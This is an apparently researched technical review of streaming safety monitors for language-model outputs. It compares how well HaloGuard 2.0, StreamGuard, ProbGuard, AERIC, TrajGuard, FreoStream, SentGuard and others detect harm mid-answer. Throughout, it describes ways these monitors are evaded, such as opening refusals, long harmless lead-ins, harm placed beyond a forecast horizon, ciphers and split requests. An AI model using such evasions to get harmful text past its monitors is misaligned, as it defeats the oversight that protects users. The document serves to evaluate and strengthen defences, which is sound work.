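The matched-pair test has 332 prompts, each with one answer that turns harmful midway and one that stays safe. For the detective novel, the prompt might ask what the book is like, and both answers might discuss the house and the suspects at similar length, but only one would go on to name the murderer. A monitor gets the pair right if it flags only the harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues finalized the test before they wrote any corrective training data, and it shares no prompts with the training sets.

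The first model's results were poor:

| Alarm on the harmful answer | Alarm on the safe answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 13.9% |
| yes | yes | 45.8% |
| no | no | 40.4% |
| no | yes | 0% |

In 86% of the pairs, the model treated the two answers alike. The obvious thing they have in common is the prompt.

If anything, the zero in the last row suggests that the monitor did respond to the harmful text in some pairs, though not nearly often enough. It got 46 pairs right and none backwards, whereas random differences between the answers would have made it get some backwards too. Lenin and colleagues argue instead that the monitor must be going by the prompt, because one that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. But a perfect monitor would read the answers and never get a pair backwards.

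The timing of false alarms is better evidence for the shortcut. In a later, intermediate version of the model, 37.4% of false alarms on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the answer. The score at the first token was 0.59 on safe answers that the model later flagged and 0.24 on those it did not. One token contains almost no information about an answer, so most of that difference must come from the prompt.

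### Alarms that come before the harm

The first model stopped 60% of the 332 harmful answers, and its median first alarm on them came 40 tokens before the onset of harm. It also stopped 46% of the safe answers, so a test with only harmful answers would have overstated how well it detects harm.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on a timing test that contains no safe answers. Without them, the test can't distinguish an alarm based on the prompt from a real forecast, and it counts both as on time.

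Boundary detectors also fire early on answers that were not designed to test for late harm. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor of Li and colleagues both tended to fire before that token. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to keywords that set the monitors off too easily. That is plausible, since neither monitor was designed to look ahead, but the monitors could also have reacted to the prompt or correctly guessed what came next, and alarm times alone cannot show which happened.

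A complementary weakness of the matched-pair test is that it can fail a monitor whose forecasts are correct. If 60% of the likely answers to a prompt turn harmful, a perfect forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 stops both answers in the pair at the first token. This counts as a failure on the test, and the reader of the safe answer would agree, even though the forecast was correct.

The two explanations predict different scores after the two answers diverge. A forecaster's score should fall as the safe answer continues harmlessly and rise as the other answer approaches the onset of harm. A monitor that relies on the prompt should score both answers about the same until the harmful text arrives. Comparing the scores between the divergence and the onset would test this. Lenin and colleagues report first alarms, which are final, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. They also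 didn't run StreamGuard on the pairs, although it would be an obvious candidate for this test.

### Corrective answers

To break the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues sorted the first model's errors into types and generated 106,043 new answers to target them. Each safe answer is paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe answers (51.2%) open with harmless text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The team generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began.

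Two earlier attempts show why the pairs had to be so closely matched. In one, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the monitor began to treat whole topics as safe.

In the other attempt, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe answers. The share of test pairs that the monitor got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to writing style, because the monitor could predict the label by recognizing which model had written the answer. So a monitor can do very well on matched pairs without learning much about harm. In the final corrective set, the same model writes both answers in a pair.

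A subtler version of this problem may remain. An answer made from two separately generated pieces could have a slight break where they meet, perhaps an abrupt change of tone, and a monitor could learn to react to the break. Doing so would raise its test score, because the test answers came from the same pipeline as the corrective data. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours models trained on their corrective data and recommend reading its results alongside the benchmarks.

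SingStreamBench, the earlier test set with long harmless openings, has a similar bias, because the language model that marked its onsets had also annotated the training data for SingProbe, the monitor introduced with it. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three monitors on SingStreamBench by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. SingProbe scored 98.6%, Qwen3Guard-Stream 94.5% and a lightweight monitor called ToRA 92.8%. On the 813 harmful answers from the Qwen Team, with each monitor limited to 5% false alarms, SingProbe came last. It caught 71.8%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 83.6% for ToRA.

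### The price of averaging

In an early round, further training on the corrective answers lowered the average benchmark F1 of a copy of the first model from 72.8% to 69.1%. Retraining from scratch on both datasets gave 70.7%. Lenin and colleagues explain that the corrective model's scores for safe and unsafe answers lie closer together, so no single threshold separates them well.

They therefore released an average of the two models. Every parameter in the released version is the midpoint between its value in the first model and its value in the corrective model:

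$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{first}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{corrective}}.$$

Averaging often works when one model is a further-trained copy of the other, and here it raised F1 to 83.6% and cut false alarms by 38%. But it also brought back some of the prompt shortcut. In another early round, the team compared the equal average with the corrective model alone, using the same stopping rule:

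| Model | Onset recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 47.6% | 81.0% |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3% |

Lenin and colleagues don't define onset recall exactly, but it seems to be the share of answers with mid-answer harm that the monitor catches. If so, the equal average missed more than half of them. The released model comes from a later round and may do better, but the results don't include its onset recall or matched-pair score, which a developer worried about late harm would most want to see.

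The better choice of model depends on how often harm starts late in an answer. If it does so in only 2% of harmful answers, as in the first training set, a model with onset recall 25 points higher catches one extra harmful answer in 200. If an attacker makes the harm start late in every answer, that model catches one extra in four. The benchmarks are much closer to the first case, so choosing a model by its F1 assumes that nobody is deliberately back-loading harm.

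The problem is worse outside English. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 covers 17 languages, but its main training data have only one label per answer, so the team labelled every unsafe answer as unsafe from its first token. The same kind of labelling produced the shortcut in the first English model. The multilingual version's F1 of 83.1% is therefore very weak evidence of how well it detects late harm.

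### Opening refusals, long lead-ins and leaked text

Lenin and colleagues found that harmful content could evade an earlier version of their monitor if it came after an opening refusal or a long harmless passage.

A monitor that has learned to flag harmful prompts unless the answer refuses would be especially easy to fool with an opening refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in several widely used classifiers. They identified a likely cause in WildGuardMix, a popular training set in which none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts is labeled harmful. The weakness may also affect forecasters, since the version of Qwen3Guard that grades StreamGuard's rollouts has a mild form of it. HaloGuard addresses this by training on answers that refuse and then comply. Feng and colleagues instead suppressed a small set of internal components in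 existing classifiers, which cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining.

Long lead-ins make harm harder for classifiers to detect for more than one reason. *LongGuard* (2026) distinguishes dilution, in which a short harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text as the text grows, from problems caused by length itself. Its test surrounds a harmful passage with neutral text, and a control repeats the passage until it fills the same length. If a classifier fails only on the version with neutral text, the cause is dilution rather than length.

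HaloGuard 2.0 scores each token, which should make it less prone to dilution than a classifier that gives one verdict on the whole text. It was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, so it scores longer answers in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, and takes the higher score where they overlap. Either window alone would miss harm at the other end of a long answer. Together they cover roughly twice the training length, so HaloGuard 2.0 still doesn't score the middle of a very long answer.

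The second window is also harder to use on a live answer than on a finished one, because the end of the text keeps moving as the model writes and the window has to move with it. Lenin and colleagues report speed measurements for contexts of up to about 1,500 tokens, where one window is enough.

Lenin and colleagues track both evasions in a weekly red-teaming programme, along with attempts to disguise harmful content by changing its format. Outside participants attack a system protected by HaloGuard 2.0 and by an earlier Astroware monitor that reads prompts. If an attack gets a harmful answer past both monitors, the team marks where the harm begins, pairs the answer with a safe one and adds both to the next round of training. This tests the system under more realistic conditions than any fixed benchmark, but they give no success rates for attacks on the new monitor.

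Mishra and colleagues leave the same problem open. On a measure that combines precision and recall, classifiers that read only the first 30% of an answer reached about 85–95% of their full-text performance. But these were ordinary answers, and the researchers concede that an attacker could open with a harmless preamble or delay the harm until after a check.

Even a correct alarm comes slightly after the harm begins, so without a buffer some harmful text reaches the user. On the Qwen Team's 813 answers, *Run One, Get Two* reports a median delay of 7 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 5 for ToRA. ToRA's delay is shorter partly because it needs only one high score to raise an alarm. Computing the score also takes time. HaloGuard 2.0 needs about 24 milliseconds per step when it monitors 64 answers at once, and a model that produces a token every 10 milliseconds would write two more tokens during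 that step.

### A higher F1 than StreamGuard's

HaloGuard 2.0 and StreamGuard were both run on the same six benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0 has the higher average, but StreamGuard is ahead on four of them:

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | StreamGuard, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.4% | 83.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| BeaverTails | 83.0% | 86.6% |
| XSTest | 85.4% | 89.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
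| WildGuard | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Average F1 | 83.6% | 81.9% |

Matching a monitor ten times its size is impressive, but the two weren't compared on equal terms. Lenin and colleagues seeded their corrective data partly with errors that their model had made on these six benchmarks. They blocked exact copies and near-duplicates of the test answers, but the new examples still target the kinds of mistake the model made on the benchmarks. The held-out F1 of 83.3% doesn't correct for this, because only the thresholds were held out. Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard had a different advantage, because its training data overlapped with three of the benchmarks. The stopping rules also differ, and StreamGuard's figures are averages over three training runs.

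Labeling mistakes in the benchmark make a lead of 1.7 points hard to interpret. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate model made on the benchmark and judged that 19.4% of them, or about 600 of the 12,347 test answers, were mistakes in the labels.

The two benchmarks on which HaloGuard 2.0 leads also have little to do with late harm. Its first model, which got only 13.9% of the matched pairs right, already scored 91.6% on HarmBench and 71.7% on SafeRLHF, higher than StreamGuard on both.

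### When a harmless opening helps the monitor

A harmless opening can make later harm easier to notice. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a model that generates short videos and shows each piece to the viewer as soon as it is ready. Each unsafe prompt in their test had one version in which the harm began immediately and another in which an ordinary scene came first. They measured exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the monitor stops the 81-frame video.

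The results below are average exposures for two kinds of monitor. An image classifier scores each frame separately, while a video model scores each clip as a sequence. "Harmful sequences" are events that are dangerous because of the order in which things happen, although no single frame looks harmful.

| Harm | Start | No monitor | Image classifier | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | immediate | 54.6 | 8.4 | 0.02 |
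| Violence | late | 40.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Disturbing imagery | immediate | 59.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| Disturbing imagery | late | 39.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Pornography | immediate | 68.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Pornography | late | 60.1 | 28.0 | 0 |
| Harmful sequences | immediate | 15.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Harmful sequences | late | 12.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

For harmful sequences, the video model let through fewer frames when the harm came late. Cao and colleagues suggest that the ordinary opening gives the model something to compare the change with. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The model stopped 17 of the 36 videos with immediate harm and 23 of the 38 with late harm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also warn that a difference of one or two frames means little in groups of this size.

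Contrast also can't explain all the results in the table. The image classifier did better on late violence and late disturbing imagery, even though it scores each frame separately and can't compare frames. Part of the improvement must come from the videos themselves, which contain fewer harmful frames when the harm starts later. Contrast also doesn't explain why the video model did worse on late violence than on immediate violence.

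Cao and colleagues found the opposite effect in another experiment, where they changed the prompt partway through 360 videos, usually from a harmless request to an unsafe one. To save computing time, their system checks the generator's internal state with a lightweight monitor and calls the video model only when something looks suspicious. After an unsafe switch, this system reduced average exposure only from 10.9 frames to 6.6, while running the video model on every piece reduced it to 1.5. The generator's memory still held the harmless opening, so the picture changed before the internal state did.

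## Forecasts from hidden states, token probabilities and predicted summaries

Cao and colleagues' lightweight monitor read the video generator's internal state, which changed too late to help. But several groups working on language models expect harm to be detectable in the internal state before it appears in the text. At every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. StreamGuard and HaloGuard 2.0 use neither hidden states nor probabilities, although whoever runs the guarded model has access to both.

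*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts from the hidden states after a single token whether the finished answer will be harmful. *AERIC* (2026), *Kelp* and *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follow the hidden states through the whole answer. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities. *FreoStream* works from the text and writes a short prediction of what comes next. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it makes no forecast and waits for each sentence to end.

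| Monitor | What it reads | What it estimates | How far ahead | Evasions in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | hidden states after the first token | whether the finished answer is harmful | to the end | jailbreak prompts |
| AERIC | hidden states at each token | whether harm is about to begin | 16 tokens | none, only plain harmful requests |
| Kelp | hidden states at each token | whether the answer has turned harmful | hardly at all | adversarial prompts, one late-harm example |
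| TrajGuard | hidden states at each token | whether they resemble those for malicious requests | not at all | 12 jailbreaks |
| ProbGuard | token probabilities, first 5 to 20 tokens | share of continuations that are unsafe | 512 tokens | 6 jailbreaks |
| FreoStream | text | a summary of the likely continuation | no fixed distance | 4 jailbreaks |
| SentGuard | text, one sentence at a time | whether the prefix is unsafe | not at all | answers with gradual harm |

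None of the seven has a matched-pair test of late harm like the one for HaloGuard 2.0.

### A forecast after one token

To train ForeSight, Wang and colleagues had two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, answer prompts from five safety collections. Three other language models judged the finished answers, and the team kept only the answers on which all three agreed. The team then used a simple classifier for each layer to find the parts of the hidden state that best separated harmful answers from safe ones. Merging the parts that rise and fall together reduced the input from 92,160 numbers to 648 in one case. A small network turns the merged input into a probability.

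One token is plausibly enough to forecast harm in many answers, because the first token often commits a model to refusing or complying. Late harm is harder to forecast, because the first hidden state might reflect an instruction to turn harmful later but can't reveal a turn that depends on random choices still to come.

ForeSight's results on jailbreaks are modest. On Llama's answers to WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts modelled on real ones, ForeSight had an F1 of 70.5%. The generative Qwen3Guard, which received the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, had 69.1%. On Qwen3's answers, the F1 scores were 72.5% for ForeSight and 69.1% for Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard classified more answers correctly (85.3% against 82.6%). These F1 scores seem to be averages over the harmful and safe classes, so they aren't comparable with those for StreamGuard or HaloGuard 2.0.

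The test sets are also very small. The accuracy figures imply about 100 answers in each WildJailbreak test. ForeSight's largest lead, 26.5 points on Qwen3's answers to a set called HarmEval, appears to depend on a single harmful answer. The published scores fit a test set of 94 answers with one harmful answer, which both ForeSight and the runner-up, Llama Guard 3, flagged. ForeSight raised one false alarm and Llama Guard 3 raised nine.

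Wang and colleagues also trained ForeSight on HarmEval and tested it on WildJailbreak, which is a more informative test for evasion. It classified at most 59% of Llama's answers correctly, while calling every answer safe would have scored 72%. A monitor trained only on ordinary harmful requests may therefore be of little use against jailbreaks, even if it can read the model's hidden states.

Wang and colleagues also sorted ForeSight's mistakes into types. It missed harmful answers that included warnings or disclaimers, and harmful answers to prompts framed as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Its false alarms included safe replies to sensitive prompts, so to some extent it classifies the prompt, as the first HaloGuard model did. Running ForeSight again later in the answer isn't a simple fix, because a first-token classifier applied to later tokens without retraining stayed fairly accurate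 on Llama but became less accurate on Qwen3.

### Sixteen tokens of warning

AERIC comes closer to predicting when harm will begin. It is meant for implicit harm, such as a polite, supportive reply that nudges someone towards a dangerous decision. If $o$ is the onset, the training label for its forecasting part at token $t$ is

$$z_t = \mathbb{1}[\,0 \le o - t \le 16\,].$$

For an answer that turns harmful at token 150, tokens 134 to 150 have the label 1 and all others have 0, including the harmful tokens after 150. This is a purer forecasting target than StreamGuard's, which stays high once the harm has begun.

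The full monitor combines the forecast $f_t$ with two other scores. A "support" score $c_t$ is high when the answer looks like safe help, and a "residual" score $r_t$ is high when the hidden state has moved away from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers. The combined score is

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. A running average then smooths it from token to token.

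*AERIC* reports how much each part contributes. The figures below are AUC, for which guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Forecast and support | 69.9% | 84.3% |
| Full AERIC | 71.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 68.3% | 82.2% |

The forecast alone does no better than Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety, a set of unsafe dialogue replies, and much worse on Harmful Advice. Most of AERIC's advantage on Harmful Advice comes from recognising safe help. These figures are based on the monitor's score at the end of each answer, so they don't measure how early a warning comes.

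A second experiment measures timing. Qwen3-8B, instructed not to refuse, answered 320 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench. AERIC flagged 58% of the answers within the first 8 tokens and 64% within the first 64. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 11% within 64 tokens, and two other text classifiers flagged 14% and 22%.

Nobody labelled the answers, so the reason for this apparently large lead is unclear. The text classifiers may have missed a great deal of harm, or AERIC may have flagged many harmless answers because the requests were harmful. The very early alarms make the second explanation hard to dismiss, especially since AERIC keeps a summary of the prompt. Its threshold also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe answers in the calibration data. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm that follows several harmless paragraphs.

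### Following the hidden states through the answer

Kelp keeps a running memory of risk, which it updates at every token from the guarded model's hidden state. Two learned gates control how quickly new evidence replaces old evidence. After each update, Kelp extends the latest change slightly:

$$s_t = s'_t + \Delta t\,(s'_t - s_{t-1}).$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the previous memory and $s'_t$ is the updated one. *Kelp* presents this step as a way to anticipate rising risk. But $\Delta t$ is 1/2048 in use, so the step adds about 0.05% of the latest change, and Kelp is in effect a detector with a memory.

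Its training method matters more for late harm. The training data have one label per answer, which the developers apply only to the last ten tokens. They label the first ten tokens safe in every answer, and penalise abrupt changes and drops in predicted risk for the tokens in between. Sharma and colleagues instead copied a harmful answer's label to its opening.

Teaching Kelp that answers tend to start safe apparently prevents many false alarms. On answers to prompts from WildGuard, a version with the memory but without this training had an F1 of 84.3% when it judged finished answers, but 50.9% when any flagged token could stop the answer. Adding the training raised the second score to 83.3%.

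*Kelp* includes one example of an answer that turns harmful after a disclaimer. The monitor's scores run from 0.24 to 0.48 during the disclaimer, rise from 0.53 to 0.80 as the answer sets up a "hypothetical experiment", and exceed 0.9 once it describes concrete technical steps. A threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the answer before those steps. This is how a monitor should handle back-loaded harm, but it is a single example that the developers chose.

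StreamGuardBench, the benchmark introduced with Kelp, can't show how typical the example is because its labels apply to whole answers. It measures whether a monitor fires, but not whether it fires in time. It contains about 268,000 prompts with answers from the ten models that a monitor might have to guard, which avoids testing a monitor on another model's style of writing.

Liu and colleagues give the best evidence that hidden states can reveal harm that a prompt disguises. They recorded hidden states for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions and used them to define a benign region and a malicious region. TrajGuard then measures how far each new hidden state $h_t$ lies from the two regions:

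$$r_t = d_{\text{benign}}(h_t) - d_{\text{malicious}}(h_t).$$

The distances account for how widely the examples in each region are spread. A high $r_t$ means the state is closer to the malicious examples. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the state was often still among the benign examples, and it drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. The average drift crossed the alarm threshold after more than 37 tokens with Llama 2, but almost at once with Vicuna, an older and less guarded model.

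TrajGuard averages $r_t$ over layers and recent tokens and pauses the answer if the result stays high for three consecutive tokens. The guarded model then reads the prompt and the answer so far and decides whether to stop. Liu and colleagues report that this blocked an average of 95% of attacks across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models, with false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests. The attacks included ciphers, translation into other languages and harm spread over several turns.

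Those strong results come from the whole system, and its final decision still depends on reading the text. If the second check finds nothing wrong, TrajGuard resets its risk score and the answer continues. For encoded harm, using the guarded model as the judge may help, since a model that can write in a cipher may also be able to read it. The evidence comes from fairly small and old models, and an average over 12 attacks can hide a weak result on a single attack.

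### Calibration and the Brier score

ProbGuard's training target, the unsafe share of 16 continuations, is almost the same as StreamGuard's. For ProbGuard, the model that wrote the prefix also writes the continuations, which are at most 512 tokens long. The main difference is that ProbGuard reads the prompt and, at each step, the 50 most probable next tokens with their probabilities, so it can detect that a model nearly refused even if the chosen token shows no sign of it. It is unrelated to an earlier system, also called *ProbGuard* (2025), that predicts safety violations by AI agents.

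A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm follows. Of all the prefixes that it scores at 0.3, about 30% should lead to harmful answers. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures this by sorting forecasts into ten bins, comparing the average forecast with the average outcome in each, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. The Brier score compares each forecast $p_i$ with its own target $\hat v_i$:

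$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat v_i - p_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a test has ten prefixes from answers about the detective novel. For eight of them, no continuation names the murderer, and for the other two, half of the continuations do.

| Monitor | Score on the eight safe prefixes | Score on the two risky ones | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
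| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Monitor B is perfectly calibrated because 10% of continuations are harmful, but it is useless for deciding which answers to stop. Monitor C has the worst calibration, yet it perfectly separates risky prefixes from safe ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a monitor catches anything, but it makes the score easier to interpret, so a developer can choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a leak.

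After ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of prompts, ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.014, against 0.115 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on labels that jump from safe to unsafe at the onset, so its scores should look more like monitor C's. Rescaling its scores on separate data before measuring calibration would have made the comparison fairer.

ProbGuard's targets are noisy. Huang and colleagues found that risks estimated from 16 continuations typically differed by about 0.07 from those estimated from 128. Even a monitor that predicted the true risks exactly would therefore have a Brier score of roughly 0.005, the square of that difference.

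The safety classifier that grades the continuations adds a systematic error, since it wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers in a test. If it wrongly flags continuations at the same rate, a prefix whose continuations are all safe gets an average label of about 0.058. A prefix with 2% harmful continuations gets about 0.076, which is hard to distinguish from 0.058 with 16 samples. One would expect risks this small early in an answer that turns harmful by chance.

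### Six jailbreaks, ten tokens

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard against six published jailbreak methods, each applied to 200 harmful requests. Each monitor judged Qwen3-8B's answer after ten tokens. The table shows the average share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Monitor | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 9.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.4% |
| ProbGuard, 8B | 0.75% |

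This rate is very low for so little text, but every request in the test was harmful, so a monitor that stopped every answer would have scored 0%. Huang and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold on separate data to maximise F1, which should rule out a monitor that extreme, but they don't report a false positive rate. ProbGuard's training prompts were all harmful too, so its forecasts for ordinary requests are largely untested.

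Judging after ten tokens also favours a forecaster. Qwen3Guard-Stream is supposed to wait until something harmful appears, and in normal use it could still stop the answer at token 30, so the 9.4% includes attacks it might have caught later. ProbGuard's model card, as reproduced by FriendliAI, recommends also checking the response itself in high-risk applications.

### What a fixed horizon misses

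Let $T$ be the token at which harm begins. A forecast made at token $t$ with a horizon of $H$ tokens estimates

$$P(t < T \le t + H \mid \text{prompt and prefix}).$$

Suppose a 1,200-token answer turns harmful at token 800 because the prompt told it to. At token 10, ProbGuard's continuations reach only token 522, so they are all harmless and the correct label is 0, even though the harm is certain to come. A forecast made later in the answer could cover token 800, but Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens and tested it on prefixes of up to 20. An attacker could evade such a monitor by placing the harm late in the answer, without disguising it.

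AERIC's horizon is much shorter, but it moves with the answer, so a perfect version would raise the alarm at token 784, in time to prevent the harm. For late harm, continuing to forecast is therefore more important than forecasting far ahead. ForeSight's label, by contrast, covers the whole answer, however long, but ForeSight makes its only forecast when it has the least evidence.

A longer horizon also has drawbacks. Sampling longer continuations takes more compute, and small models may drift off topic or fail to follow a delayed instruction. The label also becomes harder to act on, because a 30% risk of harm somewhere in the next 2,000 tokens is a reason to keep watching, whereas the same risk in the next sentence may be a reason to hold the text back.

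### A forecast that can only cancel an alarm

FreoStream uses its forecast to reduce false alarms. Its first stage is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream with extra safety training. When that stage flags a token, a second version of the same model summarizes what probably comes next, reasons about the text using that summary, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

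The forecast therefore can't catch anything that the first stage misses. The developers confirmed this with an ablation, removing one part at a time. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the figures are averages over four jailbreak methods and four collections of sensitive but harmless requests.

| Version | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
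| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the forecast | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream without the extra safety training | 17.1% | 7.1% |

The forecast removes about three quarters of the wrongful refusals, and the extra training reduces jailbreaks. Each has almost no effect on the other problem. With answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the forecast cut wrongful refusals from 20.9% to 9.4%, and jailbreak success again barely changed.

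A second stage that removes most false alarms can help against evasion indirectly, by letting a developer make the first stage more sensitive and catch more late or disguised harm with the same number of wrongful refusals. *FreoStream* doesn't test this. It lists a back-loaded attack, which draws out harmless text first and then continues it into harm, but reports results only for four other attacks. Of those four, the one that turns the request into a word puzzle succeeded most often against FreoStream, in 27% of cases.

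A predicted summary can also be wrong in a way that helps an attacker. In one of the paper's examples of success, the first stage flags a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud, and the second stage clears it because the guide was requested for education. That may be the right decision in this case, but harmful requests often come with the same excuse, and a model that predicts the rest of an answer from its framing will tend to predict educational content.

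The second stage also takes time, since it may write up to 1,024 tokens before reaching a verdict. The guarded model keeps writing during that time, so without a buffer a correct alarm may come too late.

### Waiting for the end of the sentence

SentGuard holds back each sentence until it has checked the text up to that point. While it checks one sentence, the guarded model writes the next, so after the first sentence the user should notice little delay.

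This buffer is a direct alternative to a short forecast. If the next sentence is 16 tokens long, SentGuard reads the same 16 tokens that AERIC predicts, and the user hasn't seen them in either case. Reading them is bound to be more reliable than predicting them. A short-range forecast is mainly useful when an application can't delay its text, or when stopping early saves meaningful computation.

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a set of about 62,000 full and partial conversations with labels for each prefix. They took extra prefixes from around the first unsafe sentence. Many of the answers include the model's reasoning, in which harm can build up gradually. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On the WildGuard benchmark, it caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, while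 Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8% with a similar false positive rate (4.5% for SentGuard and 4.0% for Qwen3Guard-Stream).

However, the count starts at the beginning of the answer, not at the onset of harm. If 90.5% is a simple average over the five benchmarks, SentGuard must have flagged about 90% of the harmful answers in StreamSafe's own test set within two sentences. GPT-5.5, a much larger general-purpose model, flagged only 31% of them within two sentences but 89% within six, so many of them probably don't become clearly harmful until the third sentence or later.

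So SentGuard may often flag an answer before the harm appears, like other monitors meant to judge only existing text. It may also have learned to recognise the style of StreamSafe's unsafe answers, since its training data came from the same source.

### What internal signals add

In theory, reading a model's hidden states should help against jailbreaks that disguise a request from a classifier, because the guarded model still has to infer what the user is asking for in order to provide it. If the request is encoded, something in the hidden states must reflect its real meaning. The argument applies less strongly to a prompt that orders harm for later. It fails for a decomposition attack, because a model that answers one innocent-looking question may have no more information about the user's goal than the monitor does.

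The experiments only partly support this. Liu and colleagues observed the predicted drift, but ForeSight's apparent advantage over text is less convincing. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a text classifier on the first ten tokens of the same answers. Its scores on WildJailbreak are exactly those of a classifier that calls every answer safe, so it seems to have learned nothing, and outperforming it is weak evidence of an advantage.

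ProbGuard provides a better comparison. Huang and colleagues trained versions on the same target with different inputs and measured their Brier scores:

| Input | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen tokens only | 0.0159 | 0.0286 | 0.0055 |
| Token probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0227 | 0.0043 |
| Hidden states | 0.0886 | – | – |

Token probabilities helped slightly on all three models. On Qwen3-8B, the version that read ordinary tokens already had a far lower error than Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.115, so most of ProbGuard's advantage there comes from its training target. Hidden states did worst, but that may be due more to how the team used them than to what they contain. The test used ordinary harmful prompts, and internal signals might matter more when an attacker has disguised the text.

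Hidden states have a clearer advantage in speed, because the guarded model has already computed them. AERIC slowed Qwen3-8B by 2.3%, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream slowed it by 79%. Internal signals are therefore attractive as a first filter that triggers a slower monitor, which is how TrajGuard and Anthropic's newer classifiers use them.

A company can read the hidden states of its own model, but a customer using it through a commercial interface usually can't. ProbGuard needs only token probabilities, which some interfaces provide. Monitors based on hidden states also have to be fitted to each model, although their training answers can come from another model. Kelp did almost as well on Qwen3-8B when its training answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B, but noticeably worse when they came from Llama 3.1. An attacker who can test prompts against a monitor that uses internal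 signals may also find some that produce harmful answers while those signals still look harmless.

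## Anthropic's classifiers against split requests and encoded answers

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on six published jailbreak methods, none of which was designed to defeat it. A determined attacker would study the monitor and keep changing the attack until it worked. Anthropic has paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours attacking its own monitors this way, and the results are probably the best public evidence of how well streaming monitors withstand such attackers. The successful attacks relied heavily on splitting requests and disguising answers. Anthropic responded mainly by having one classifier read the request and the answer together.

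### One classifier for the request, another for the answer

The 2025 system that Sharma and colleagues describe had an input classifier that read the user's prompt and an output classifier that read the answer as the model wrote it. Both were language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on synthetic conversations. A "constitution" listed content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased them, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

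The output classifier learned to predict the verdict on the finished answer from each prefix. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens, the training loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}(y, p_t).$$

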